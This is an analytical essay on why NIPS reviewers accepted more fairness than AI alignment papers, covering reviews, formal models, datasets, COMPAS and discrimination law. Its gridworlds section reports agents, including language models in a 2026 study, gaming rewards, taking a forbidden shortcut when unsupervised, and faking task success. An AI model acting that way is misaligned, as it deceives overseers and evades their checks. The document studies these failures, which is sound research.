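Reviewers and area chairs sometimes, but not always, let the importance of a fairness paper's subject or ideas make up for weak execution. Reviewer 3 of the word-embedding paper found the idea interesting and the solution useful, but concluded that such simple mathematics did not belong at NIPS. The reviewer did not mention the harm that stereotypes might do. Reviewer 4 also considered the technical contribution limited. One reviewer of *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) still found most of its conclusions unsurprising after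 the authors' reply. A reviewer of *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (2018) thought its impact "quite limited" and its novelty inadequate for the conference.

Severe criticism was common. Shah and colleagues report that at least one reviewer flagged a fatal flaw in 32 percent of papers submitted in 2016. Favourable scores were also common, and 57 percent of reviews gave an impact score of 3 or more, which reviewers were supposed to reserve for the top 30 percent of papers.

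### What reviewers held against alignment papers

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* received the least enthusiastic reviews of the four alignment papers in the table. It models teaching a robot as a game in which the human and the robot share one reward that only the human knows, and shows that instructive demonstrations can work better than optimal behaviour. Reviewer 1 was not convinced that this would be useful in practice, because there was no experiment with real data. Reviewer 2 liked the unifying framework but called some proofs "hand wavy" and the results straightforward. Reviewer 4 thought that one proof was wrong or unclear because it contradicted a definition elsewhere in the supplement, and that another was mathematically unsound.

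These complaints are about rigour, depth and evidence, and reviewers made most of them about fairness papers too. One reviewer called the word-embedding paper "straightforward", and the equal opportunity paper was criticised for proofs that were hard to follow. But no reviewer of the three fairness papers in the table said outright that a proof was wrong. A paper with a suspect proof and no real data would probably be criticised in any subject.

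*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is the best evidence that alignment papers could benefit from the same generosity. NIPS accepted it despite two lukewarm or negative reviews, treating it about as generously as any fairness paper here. Reviewer 2, in a three-sentence review, called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones. Reviewer 3 hesitated to accept the paper because its main advance was to scale up a known approach with deep neural networks. They also doubted a result in which an agent trained on simulated preferences did better than one trained on the true reward, since the preferences came from that reward and should have contained less information. The paper's explanation, that the learned reward was smoother, did not satisfy them. Only Reviewer 1 was enthusiastic. They recommended acceptance because the problem was important, the approach interesting and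 the experiments well conducted, and they expected the paper to get a lot of attention.

The reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* liked the problem from the start. Reviewer 1 welcomed its "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem" and called the formulation elegant, but wanted a realistic task in place of toy examples. Reviewer 2's main objection was to the calculation at the centre of the paper. That calculation infers the true reward $w^*$ from the written reward $\tilde w$. By Bayes' rule, as the reviewer wrote it out:

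$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) = \frac{P(\tilde w \mid w^*)\,P(w^*)}{\int P(\tilde w \mid w^*)\,P(w^*)\,dw^*}$$

The integral in the denominator runs over possible true rewards, but the paper described it as running over possible written ones. The reviewer feared "substantial confusion" about the paper's core idea, though they suspected that the only problem was the notation. The authors cleared this up in their reply, and the reviewer raised the paper's score.

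*Occam's razor* divided its reviewers most. Reviewer 1 found it very high-level and said it made strong claims about human irrationality without any experiments on people. They thought researchers already knew that many rewards can explain the same behaviour and that the paper offered few solutions, so they were unsure it could have much impact. Reviewer 2 thought its quality, originality and significance were excellent.

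Reviewer 3 called the central insight important but criticized the argument for it. The proof requires a certain function of a person's planning and goals to be complex even for somebody who already knows how that person behaves. Its complexity must exceed five times a constant, and the reviewer thought the five looked contrived to make the proof work and the constant might be very large. The reviewer also pointed out that in 2017 Everitt and colleagues had already proved something close to the paper's first theorem. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer about the complexity assumption but not about the theorem's novelty.

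NIPS accepted the paper without any experiments, as it had accepted *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* the year before. It also accepted *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), on how several learning agents can cope with people interrupting them. Reviewer 2 called the setting "very limited" and suggested adding some synthetic experiments. Reviewer 3 thought that the problem was important and that the example of self-driving cars showed why the research was needed.

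Alignment reviewers in the table asked for more tests or data about as often as fairness reviewers did, three times in 13 compared with four in 14. The alignment reviewers' requests were more demanding because all three called for evidence from real tasks or real people, while the fairness reviewers mostly wanted more comparisons and benchmarks for methods the authors had already tried on real records or text.

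### Adding the less famous papers

The table below applies the same rule to eight more fairness papers and one more alignment paper. It includes *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), whose reviewers had mild complaints, mostly about presentation. None called the work important, though one called it "pretty valuable".

| Paper | Subject | Reviewers who called it important |
|---|---|---|
| *Avoiding Discrimination* | Fairness | 3 of 3 |
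| *From Parity to Preference* | Fairness | 1 of 3 |
| *On Fairness and Calibration* | Fairness | 2 of 3 |
| *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* | Fairness | 2 of 3 |
| *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* | Fairness | 3 of 3 |
| *Empirical Risk Minimization* | Fairness | 1 of 4 |
| *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* | Fairness | 0 of 3 |
| *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity* | Fairness | 1 of 3 |
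| *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* | Alignment | 1 of 3 |

Across the 55 reviews in the two tables, 20 of 39 fairness reviewers and four of 16 alignment reviewers called the work important. If reviewers in both fields were equally likely to say this, chance would produce a gap this large in favour of fairness about 7 percent of the time. The true probability is higher, because reviewers of the same paper read the same introduction and tend to react to it similarly. The difference is probably real but modest. The counts also can't show whether reviewers cared more about fairness or whether fairness authors better explained why their work mattered.

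### No complaints about superintelligence

None of the 16 alignment reviewers complained about superintelligence, distant risks or speculation. Two used "value alignment" as the name of an ordinary research problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentioned King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Alignment researchers often use the story to illustrate a badly chosen goal. The paper's Reviewer 3 asked for more detail about the story, since some readers might not know it. A reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* wanted a clear definition of reward hacking, and proposed a drawing of a race track on which an agent earns a high reward by cutting corners or driving over people.

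Reviewers may not have held the subject's association with superintelligence against it, or the papers may have contained nothing for them to object to. Judging by the reviewers' summaries, these papers were about robots, grid worlds, Atari games and self-driving cars, and a sceptic about superhuman machines could accept any of them without changing their mind. NIPS may have rejected papers that dwelt on such machines, or researchers may never have submitted them. The reviews do show that not every alignment paper had to get past reviewers who openly resented the subject.

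The closest thing to a political objection in the sample concerns a fairness paper. Reviewer 3 of *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* thought its biggest weakness was that it called any difference in error between groups "discrimination". They argued that a program predicting who will become a quarterback in the National Football League will make more errors about men than about women, because no woman has ever played there, and that nobody would call that discrimination. They would have given the paper an 8 if it had used a neutral word such as "disparities". The authors defended their wording, and the reviewer expressed disappointment.

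The same reviewer wrote that insights people could readily apply were "a rare achievement for FATML papers", referring to the workshop series where the field had formed. The paper was accepted despite this remark, which dismisses a whole subject in the way one might expect reviews of alignment papers to do.

### Who called themselves experts?

In 2016 reviewers rated their confidence on a three-point scale. "Expert" meant that they had read the paper in detail, knew the area and were quite certain of their opinion. "Confident" meant that they had understood it all reasonably well, and "less confident" that they might have missed significant parts. Two of the six reviewers of the equal opportunity paper called themselves experts, compared with one of five for the word-embedding paper and none of four for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

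This is consistent with NIPS having reviewers who knew fairness but few who knew alignment, though the numbers are too small to establish it. If three expert ratings were assigned at random among these 15 reviews, all three would go to fairness papers 36 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues found that senior researchers reported more confidence than PhD students, so some "expert" ratings may reflect seniority rather than knowledge of the topic.

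Having expert reviewers did not reliably help a paper either. Reviewers 1 and 4 of the equal opportunity paper were experts. Reviewer 1 thought it excellent, but Reviewer 4 wanted more comparisons and knew of earlier work that already contained the basic idea. The least confident reviewer found the most serious flaw. The *Occam's razor* reviewer who evidently knew the alignment literature best challenged the first theorem's novelty, but also best understood why the rest of the paper mattered. More alignment specialists among the reviewers would probably have made the criticism better informed, but would not necessarily have led to more acceptances.

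### One paper at three conferences

Two conferences had turned down *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, and the file its author posted also contains their reviews. The first was FAT*, the fairness community's own conference, which accepted 17 of 72 full submissions for its 2018 meeting, or 24 percent, almost the same rate as NIPS in 2016. Two reviewers voted for a weak rejection and one for acceptance. One of the two who voted to reject found the message convincing, but thought it a "huge stretch" to discard a whole class of methods after one comparison on real data. The other pointed out that researchers had discussed the topic before.

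KDD, a leading data-mining conference, rejected the paper next. One reviewer called the problem "interesting, important and timely", and another called fairness "a very important, timely topic" with potentially high social value. The second reviewer also said the paper had misleading claims and pretentious language, and recommended rejection. The other two were willing to accept it if somebody else would champion it, but nobody did. At NIPS, the area chair championed it.

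The authors revised the paper between submissions, so NIPS may have received a better version. Even so, the KDD reviews are a reason to be cautious about the counts above. Reviewers lose nothing by calling a subject important, and they can then vote against the paper. If reviews of rejected fairness papers contain as much of this praise as reviews of accepted ones, the praise does little to explain why papers were accepted. Area chairs, whose reasons NIPS did not publish, may have mattered more. The file also weakens the idea that people who cared about fairness readily accepted fairness papers, since the first conference to reject this one was devoted to fairness.

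One file cannot represent a whole field's rejected papers, and there is no comparable file from an alignment author. It can also be hard to trace how a paper reached NIPS. Madras, Zemel and Pitassi presented *Predict Responsibly*, on models that pass difficult decisions to a person, in the workshop track of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018. NIPS accepted a paper of that name later that year, and one of its reviewers thought the authors made a good case for their approach. The workshop listing alone does not show whether the main ICLR programme had rejected the paper first.

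ICLR is the obvious place to look for more evidence because it also publishes reviews of rejected papers. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2019 statistics* count 496 rejections among 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 921 among 1,579 for 2019. *ICLR analysis*, a public dataset, contains every review from 2019. Somebody could find the rejected papers on fairness and alignment and read the reviewers' objections. If reviewers dismissed the alignment papers as speculative but made no comparable complaint about the fairness papers, that would be evidence of hostility, which the reviews of accepted papers don't provide.

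## Was fairness easier to formalise and to test on data?

One natural explanation is that fairness was more tractable. By 2018, researchers could state fairness problems in mathematics, study them with methods reviewers already knew, and check each other's results on shared data. Alignment research had plenty of mathematics and used some familiar methods, but it had very little shared data.

### Fairness as a constraint on ordinary classification

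Suppose 100 applicants in one group and 50 in another would repay a loan, and a lender's model approves 80 of the first and 30 of the second. The true positive rate, the share of these applicants who are approved, is 0.8 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match, so the model fails by 0.2.

The lender can close the gap by lowering the second group's cut-off until the model approves 40 of that group's 50 qualified applicants. That corrects ten mistaken refusals, but the model also approves some people who will default. If there are 16 of them, the model makes six more mistakes than before, and its accuracy across all 300 applicants falls by two percentage points. Anyone with the same records can recompute these numbers or try to close the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy.

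The general problem looks much like ordinary classification, in which a program searches for the model $h$ with the fewest errors. Fairness adds a condition:

$$\min_h \Pr\{h(X)\neq Y\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bigl|\Pr\{h(X)=1 \mid A=a, Y=1\}-\Pr\{h(X)=1 \mid Y=1\}\bigr| \le c \ \text{ for each group } a$$

Here $X$ is what the lender knows about an applicant, and $c$ is how much unfairness the lender will tolerate. In the example, the overall true positive rate is 110 out of 150, or about 0.73. The first group's rate is 0.07 higher and the second group's is 0.13 lower, so a tolerance of 0.05 would rule out the original model.

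*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve many problems of this form with software not designed for fairness. The method is a game between two players. One sets a penalty for each violation of the fairness condition, and the other trains a classifier to minimise its errors plus those penalties. The penalties give some mistakes more weight than others, so that refusing a qualified applicant from the second group, for example, counts for more than refusing one from the first. Standard learning programs already accept such weights. The players repeat this until neither can gain much by changing its choice, and the final model picks at random among the classifiers trained along the way. Agarwal and colleagues proved a limit on the number of rounds, and ran the method with off-the-shelf logistic regression and boosted decision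 trees.

Hardt and colleagues' method required even less of the lender. It leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts only the cut-offs afterwards, using each person's score, group and outcome. They also used their credit-score data to calculate what different rules would cost a lender. The table gives profit as a share of what the lender could earn with the most profitable cut-off for each group.

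| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | The same cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same, and also equal approval rates among people who would default | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates for whole groups | 69.8% |

The calculation behind these percentages counts a default on any of a person's accounts, because this shows the differences between the rules more clearly. Such defaults are far more common than defaults on one new loan, so the percentages are not a forecast for a real bank. Equal opportunity probably appealed to a machine learning audience because a perfect predictor satisfies it automatically, and because meeting it requires less sacrifice as prediction improves. Hardt and colleagues stressed that the rule fits the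 main aim of supervised learning, which is to build more accurate classifiers, so a reviewer could like the paper without giving up any existing standard.

### Records that already existed

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | Whether someone earns over $50,000 a year | Gender (in one test, gender and race) |
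| COMPAS, from the news organisation ProPublica | 7,918 | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Race |
| Law school study | 20,649 | Whether a student will eventually pass the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Whether someone has a prestigious occupation | Gender |

They compared it with three earlier methods, including the one from Hardt and colleagues. Nearly all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data. The new method generally matched or beat the others. This is an ordinary machine learning result, with a table of datasets, a few earlier methods for comparison and a curve showing how much accuracy each method loses.

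Researchers build benchmarks for problems they already care about, so shared data can result from a subject's popularity as well as contribute to it. For fairness, the data mostly came first. The law school study dates from 1998 and the Dutch census file from 2001, and the Adult data were in a public repository by 2013. Fairness researchers could reuse records that other people had collected for other reasons, because they needed only a file that listed each person's sex or race and a later outcome.

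Later researchers kept using the same data and methods. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) used the Adult and COMPAS datasets and trained its fair classifiers with the method from Agarwal and colleagues. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) used the credit scores again with a different criterion, which requires the likelihood of repayment to be the same across races among approved applicants, and likewise among rejected applicants. Meeting this criterion lowered accuracy from 0.8819 to 0.8676.

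All this may have affected how many fairness papers people wrote more than how reviewers judged each one. A student with a new definition could download the Adult dataset, run the existing methods and compare the results within weeks. Agarwal and colleagues presented an early version of their paper at the FAT/ML workshop in 2017, and by the time the full paper came out at ICML in 2018, other researchers had already extended it in two directions. Work accumulates quickly when researchers can reuse the data and baselines from earlier papers. This is a guess, but if it is right, the number of accepted fairness papers would have grown even if reviewers had no preference between the subjects.

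### Alignment had formal models too

Alignment researchers had no shortage of definitions. In the teaching game of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the shared reward is:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t; \theta)$$

The reward at time $t$ depends on the state of the world $s_t$, the human's action $a^H_t$, the robot's action $a^R_t$ and a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$ and updates it by watching the human. Both receive the same reward, which gives the robot a reason to learn $\theta$ and the human a reason to teach it.

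An example with paperclips and staples shows why this differs from copying an expert. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. A human who considers only their own turn should therefore make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00.

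But a robot that takes this for expert behaviour will infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees the human make one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore give up 0.02 now so that the robot produces 4.1 more later. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly one half. The example proves that people sometimes shouldn't demonstrate a task as well as they can, although inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that they do.

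The paper also linked the game to methods that reviewers of reinforcement learning papers knew. Games in which two players hold different information are extremely hard to solve in general. Here only the human has private information, and it never changes, so the game reduces to a planning problem for one agent that cannot see everything, which is still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says the game had been intractable and gives a method that reduces its complexity by an exponential factor. So alignment researchers could build on one another's formal work and publish it at a leading conference, ICML.

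*Inverse Reward Design*, where the robot treats the written reward as evidence of the true one, rests on a formal assumption about designers. They tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\middle|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

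Here $\tilde w$ is the written reward, $w^*$ is the true reward, and $\tilde M$ is the training world. The robot's route through that world is $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ records the route's relevant features, such as how much grass it crosses. The expectation is how well the robot would do by the true reward if it followed the written one, and $\beta$ is how good the designer is at writing rewards. One of the paper's reviewers wrote out the Bayes' rule calculation that turns this probability into a probability distribution over true rewards.

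If the training world contains grass and dirt but no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same routes there. The written reward is therefore no evidence about which the designer meant, and the robot stays uncertain about lava. When it later encounters some, it samples rewards the designer might have meant and picks the route with the highest worst-case score across them, which usually means avoiding the lava.

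A lack of mathematics can't explain why alignment stayed marginal. The alignment work that NIPS accepted was mostly about learning rewards, where researchers could borrow from reinforcement learning. MIRI's work on idealised agents was more mathematical, and should have suited these conferences best if precise definitions were what counted.

### No record of what people really wanted

A lending dataset records who repaid, but no dataset recorded what people truly wanted, so alignment researchers made up the true objectives for their experiments. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used a simulated human on a grid and drew 500 reward functions at random. A human who taught deliberately did better on every measure than one who only demonstrated the best route. *Inverse Reward Design* used a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with no lava,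 while the test map was 5 percent lava. The main measure was how often the robot touched lava.

Inventing the true objective is reasonable in a first test, because researchers can't measure how far a robot has strayed from an objective nobody knows. But it leaves other researchers with little to compare their results against. The two papers had no task in common. The first compared deliberate teaching with expert demonstration, and the second compared its robot with one that treated the written reward as the true objective. A researcher with a third idea would have had to choose one of these invented environments or build another.

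The toy worlds also left doubts about whether the methods would survive outside them. The robot in Lavaland avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would also steer away from an unexpected pot of gold. It did noticeably worse when its reward depended on a program that first had to classify the terrain. *Inverse Reward Design* lists these limits itself, along with its simple model of how designers go wrong, and leaves tests with people for later. And nobody is worse off when a simulated robot drives into lava, whereas each COMPAS record describes a defendant. (The fairness experiments did not change anyone's sentence either, but a reader can easily see how the same model might.)

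Two facts weaken this contrast. First, some alignment work could also use a shared test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used Atari games, where the game's own score can serve as the true objective while staying hidden from the learning agent. Second, although fairness researchers could all test against the same recorded outcomes, those outcomes may themselves be biased, as Hardt and colleagues concede and two of their reviewers complained.

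NIPS reviewers accepted several fairness and alignment papers that used no real data. The lack of such data probably did more to slow the growth of alignment research than to get papers rejected, because each new alignment paper had to supply its own problem, test and standard of success.

### A benchmark made of small grids

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) pointed out that the right dataset had often sped up machine learning, as the image collections MNIST and ImageNet did, but that AI safety had no comprehensive set of test environments. They built one that covers eight problems on grids of at most ten cells by ten. An agent moves up, down, left or right, typically losing a point for each step and gaining 50 for reaching a goal.

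Each environment has two scores. The agent sees the reward function $R$ and learns from it. The performance function $R^*$ measures what the designers actually want, and the agent never sees it. In half of the problems the two are the same, and the difficulty lies elsewhere, for example in a test map that differs from the training map. In the other half they differ:

- In the boat race, a grid version of CoastRunners, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can collect them by stepping back and forth over one tile, while the hidden score counts progress round the track.
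- In the absent supervisor problem, a short cut costs the agent 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score deducts the points every time.
- In the tomato garden, the agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, they all do.

Leike and colleagues trained two well-known learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. Both took the short cut when the supervisor was absent, moved back and forth in the boat race instead of completing laps, and went to the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. When the gap in a lake of lava was moved one cell from its position in training, average scores fell to −78.5 for A2C and −72.5 for Rainbow, and some agents went straight into the lava.

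Leike and colleagues grade an agent on a score it cannot see, which can seem unfair because the agent isn't told that using the bucket is cheating. They answer that real designers will also leave things out of their rewards, and that an agent could still do well by other means, such as asking people for feedback or preferring actions it can reverse. That seems right, but it also shows why the grids could not do for alignment what the Adult dataset did for fairness. A fairness researcher gives the program the criterion to optimise, but an alignment researcher who did that with the hidden score would have solved nothing, as Leike and colleagues say themselves. Progress would mean finding a general method that works without access to the hidden score, and a higher score on a particular grid is weak evidence of one.

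The suite also had no environment devoted to reward learning, because its designers found that problem harder to express as a gridworld. Most of the alignment papers that NIPS accepted were about reward learning. The suite came out in November 2017, so in this period only the 2018 NIPS papers could have used it.

Researchers still use the grids. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests agents on five of them and adds versions set in realistic jobs, such as moving a database. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text for language models. In the absent supervisor problem, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one.

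Çağatan and Zhao also found a high hidden score that meant little. In an environment that tests whether agents accept interruption, a Qwen model scored 41.27, close to the maximum, because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect and walked into it. DeepMind set out to supply controlled environments almost nine years earlier, but Çağatan and Zhao still name the lack of them as a major obstacle to studying reward hacking.

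### What the most cited papers valued

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021) provides some evidence about what the conferences rewarded. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable, over 3,500 in total.

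| Quality that the paper presents as desirable | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

The fairness paper by Agarwal and colleagues fits this list almost perfectly. It reports numerical results on several datasets, compares its technique with earlier methods, and shows that the technique works with many kinds of classifier. An alignment paper that presented a new problem and a toy world could count as novel, but it had less to show for performance or for building on past work. Birhane and colleagues found that most papers based their novelty on a new technique or theorem, and very few on a philosophical argument or on applying an existing method to a new area. That pattern would have put authors at a disadvantage if their main contribution was to argue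 that a problem existed, as it was for many in alignment.

Papers do not seem to have needed a stated social purpose. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need, and only 15 tried to explain how their work served one. Only two mentioned possible harms. These figures suggest that any advantage fairness papers had came at least partly from their technical form.

The study can't settle what reviewers wanted, since it covers neither rejected papers nor ordinary accepted ones. Citations measure what other researchers later found useful, not what reviewers liked. Judging which values a sentence expresses is also partly subjective, and pairs of readers agreed only moderately on the values in a given paper. But authors write with reviewers in mind, as Birhane and colleagues point out, so they probably expected reviewers to want a quality that they promote in nearly every influential paper.

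### Did the formulas hide moral choices?

Fairness may have been harder to formalise than it seemed. Cooper (2020) argues in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* that fairness researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave their moral assumptions unstated, so a sound proof can support an unfair practice.

In one of Cooper's cases, Srivastava and colleagues proposed choosing among fairness definitions by asking which best matches people's own idea of fairness in a given setting. This assumes that people judge fairness well and broadly agree about it, though the long American dispute over affirmative action suggests they don't. In the other case, Dutta and colleagues showed that a lender or employer could reduce the conflict between fairness and accuracy by gathering more information about the disadvantaged group. In their mathematics, they treat the extra data as harmless.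 Cooper replies that these groups already face more surveillance than others, and that the proposal puts the burden of achieving fair treatment on them.

A written definition, even a bad one, gives critics something to test, which is a good reply to the view that fairness looked tractable because researchers had left the hard part out. Dwork and colleagues, for example, objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Hardt and colleagues designed their criteria, including equalized odds, to avoid that fault. In the same year Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed that a score that means the same thing in every group will generally violate equalized odds, a result they could not have proved about fairness in the everyday sense.

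Hardt and colleagues proved a limit on their own approach by describing two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score uses race directly, or a stand-in such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, it uses only income, which determines how likely people are to repay and differs between races. Many people would call the first score discriminatory and the second acceptable. But the statistics that connect race, score and repayment are identical in both worlds, so no test that looks only at those statistics can tell them apart. They concluded that their criterion was a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness", and that a violation should lead to a closer look at the particular case.

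This reply answers some of Cooper's complaints better than others. A formula makes it easy to dispute what it contains, but the mathematics of Dutta and colleagues leaves out the burden of surveillance, so a reader could check every line of the proof without coming across it.

Alignment's definitions could be disputed in the same way. The cooperative game assumes a human who knows exactly what they want and never changes their mind. *Occam's razor*, published at NIPS, went further, using a proof to challenge the whole idea of inferring goals from behaviour. But critics of equal opportunity could also use the credit scores to work out who would gain or lose a loan under it, while critics of the cooperative game had to rely on argument alone.

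## Did present-day harm and existing law make fairness seem more important?

By 2016 banks, employers and courts were using statistical scores to make decisions about people, and American and European law restricted how some of those decisions could treat different groups. The worst harms that alignment researchers warned about would come from machines not yet built. A NIPS reviewer who had to score a paper's potential impact could easily picture who might benefit from a fairness paper, but might have to accept a forecast about future machines to see who would benefit from an alignment paper.

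The conference's rules left room for present-day harm and existing law to influence reviewers. In its 2016 call, reposted in Aconf's *Call for paper*, NIPS asked that papers on algorithms illustrate how the algorithm could "eventually materialize into a machine learning application". An alignment paper could meet that requirement with a household robot, but a fairness paper could point to applications already used by courts and lenders.

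### A risk score in Florida

The best-known harm of the period came from COMPAS, Northpointe software that rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. For *Machine Bias*, ProPublica collected the 2013 and 2014 scores of over 7,000 people whom police had arrested in Florida's Broward County. Its reporters then looked up which of them faced new charges within two years.

The article opens with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old, took a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for another theft.

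The first three rows below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the last can be calculated from its counts. "Flagged" means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among people who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among people who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among people COMPAS flagged | 63% | 59% |
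| Reoffended, among everybody | 51% | 39% |

Northpointe disputed the analysis, and a published rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias. Much depends on which row one reads. The third row suggests that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups, while the first suggests that black defendants suffered far more false alarms. Both can be true, because the rates are tied together:

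$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

Here $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and $m$ is the share of reoffenders whom the software misses. With Broward County's reoffending rates, a tool with $v = 0.6$ and $m = 0.35$ for both groups would wrongly flag 46 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 28 percent of the white ones. Much of the gap would therefore remain even if the tool were equally reliable for both groups by those two measures. This is a fair point in Northpointe's favour, but it doesn't help somebody with an undeserved high score, and arrest records may partly reflect where police look for crime.

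The dispute probably helped the standing of fairness research in machine learning, whoever was right. It concerned error rates, which the field's researchers calculate all the time. It also involved identifiable people affected by COMPAS, while alignment researchers could not point to anyone in a similar position. Paul Zilly, for example, had stolen a lawnmower in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal with a recommended year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's scores, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After an appeal, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said it would probably have been that length without COMPAS. By that account, the scores had added about six months to the original sentence.

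### Three days after the deadline

ProPublica's article could hardly have prompted any of the fairness papers at NIPS in 2016. NIPS (2016) closed submissions on 20 May, three days before Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) published the analysis.

ProPublica's article about Borden and Prater could have influenced the reviews. Authors began replying to their reviewers on 17 July, about eight weeks after it appeared, so a reviewer might have read it before judging a fairness paper. The little evidence available suggests the effect was small. One reviewer who explained why the equal opportunity paper mattered used an example about hiring, not courts.

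The article is more likely to have affected what people wrote the next year. Researchers had almost twelve months to respond before the NeurIPS deadline on 19 May 2017, and the number of fairness papers in the proceedings rose from three to nine. ProPublica's records also became one of the field's standard test sets. But the FAT/ML workshops had been bringing people into the subject since 2014, so the article can't explain the whole rise. And if it did lead people to write more fairness papers, more could have been accepted without reviewers becoming more favorable to them.

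### What the law gave researchers

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when an employer applies the same rule to everybody, but the rule excludes one group far more than another without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment in 1971. In 1978 federal agencies added the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

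Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer hires 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.42}{0.60} = 0.7,$$

which is below 0.8. The employer would have had to hire six more women to meet the guideline. A low ratio does not settle the matter, since the employer can try to show that the selection test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they identify a less discriminatory method that would serve the employer as well and that the employer refused to adopt.

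The guideline gave computer scientists a ready-made threshold. Feldman and colleagues turned it into a formal definition in "Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact", published at the data-mining conference KDD in 2015. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley later used both legal terms in the title of the paper that three conferences reviewed.

Lawyers also explained how a model can discriminate when nobody intends it to. "Big Data's Disparate Impact", a 2016 *California Law Review* article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, described several ways this can happen. For instance, an employer may choose a biased measure of a good worker or train a model on prejudiced past decisions. Barocas and Selbst doubted that employment law would catch many of these cases, because an employer could defend a model by showing that it predicted job performance. If they were right, the courts could not fix the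 problem alone, and technical researchers could help.

The White House encouraged research on fairness more than research on the long-term side of alignment. In May 2016 it followed its 2014 report on big data with one on algorithms and civil rights, which covered credit, hiring, college admissions and criminal justice and called for research on reducing algorithmic discrimination. A third report, in October 2016, dealt with artificial intelligence generally and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy.

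The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and companies had to comply by May 2018. The regulation gives people a qualified right to avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, and its preamble mentions preventing discrimination. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Many NIPS authors worked for companies subject to the regulation, and no legislature had passed a similar law about badly specified reward functions.

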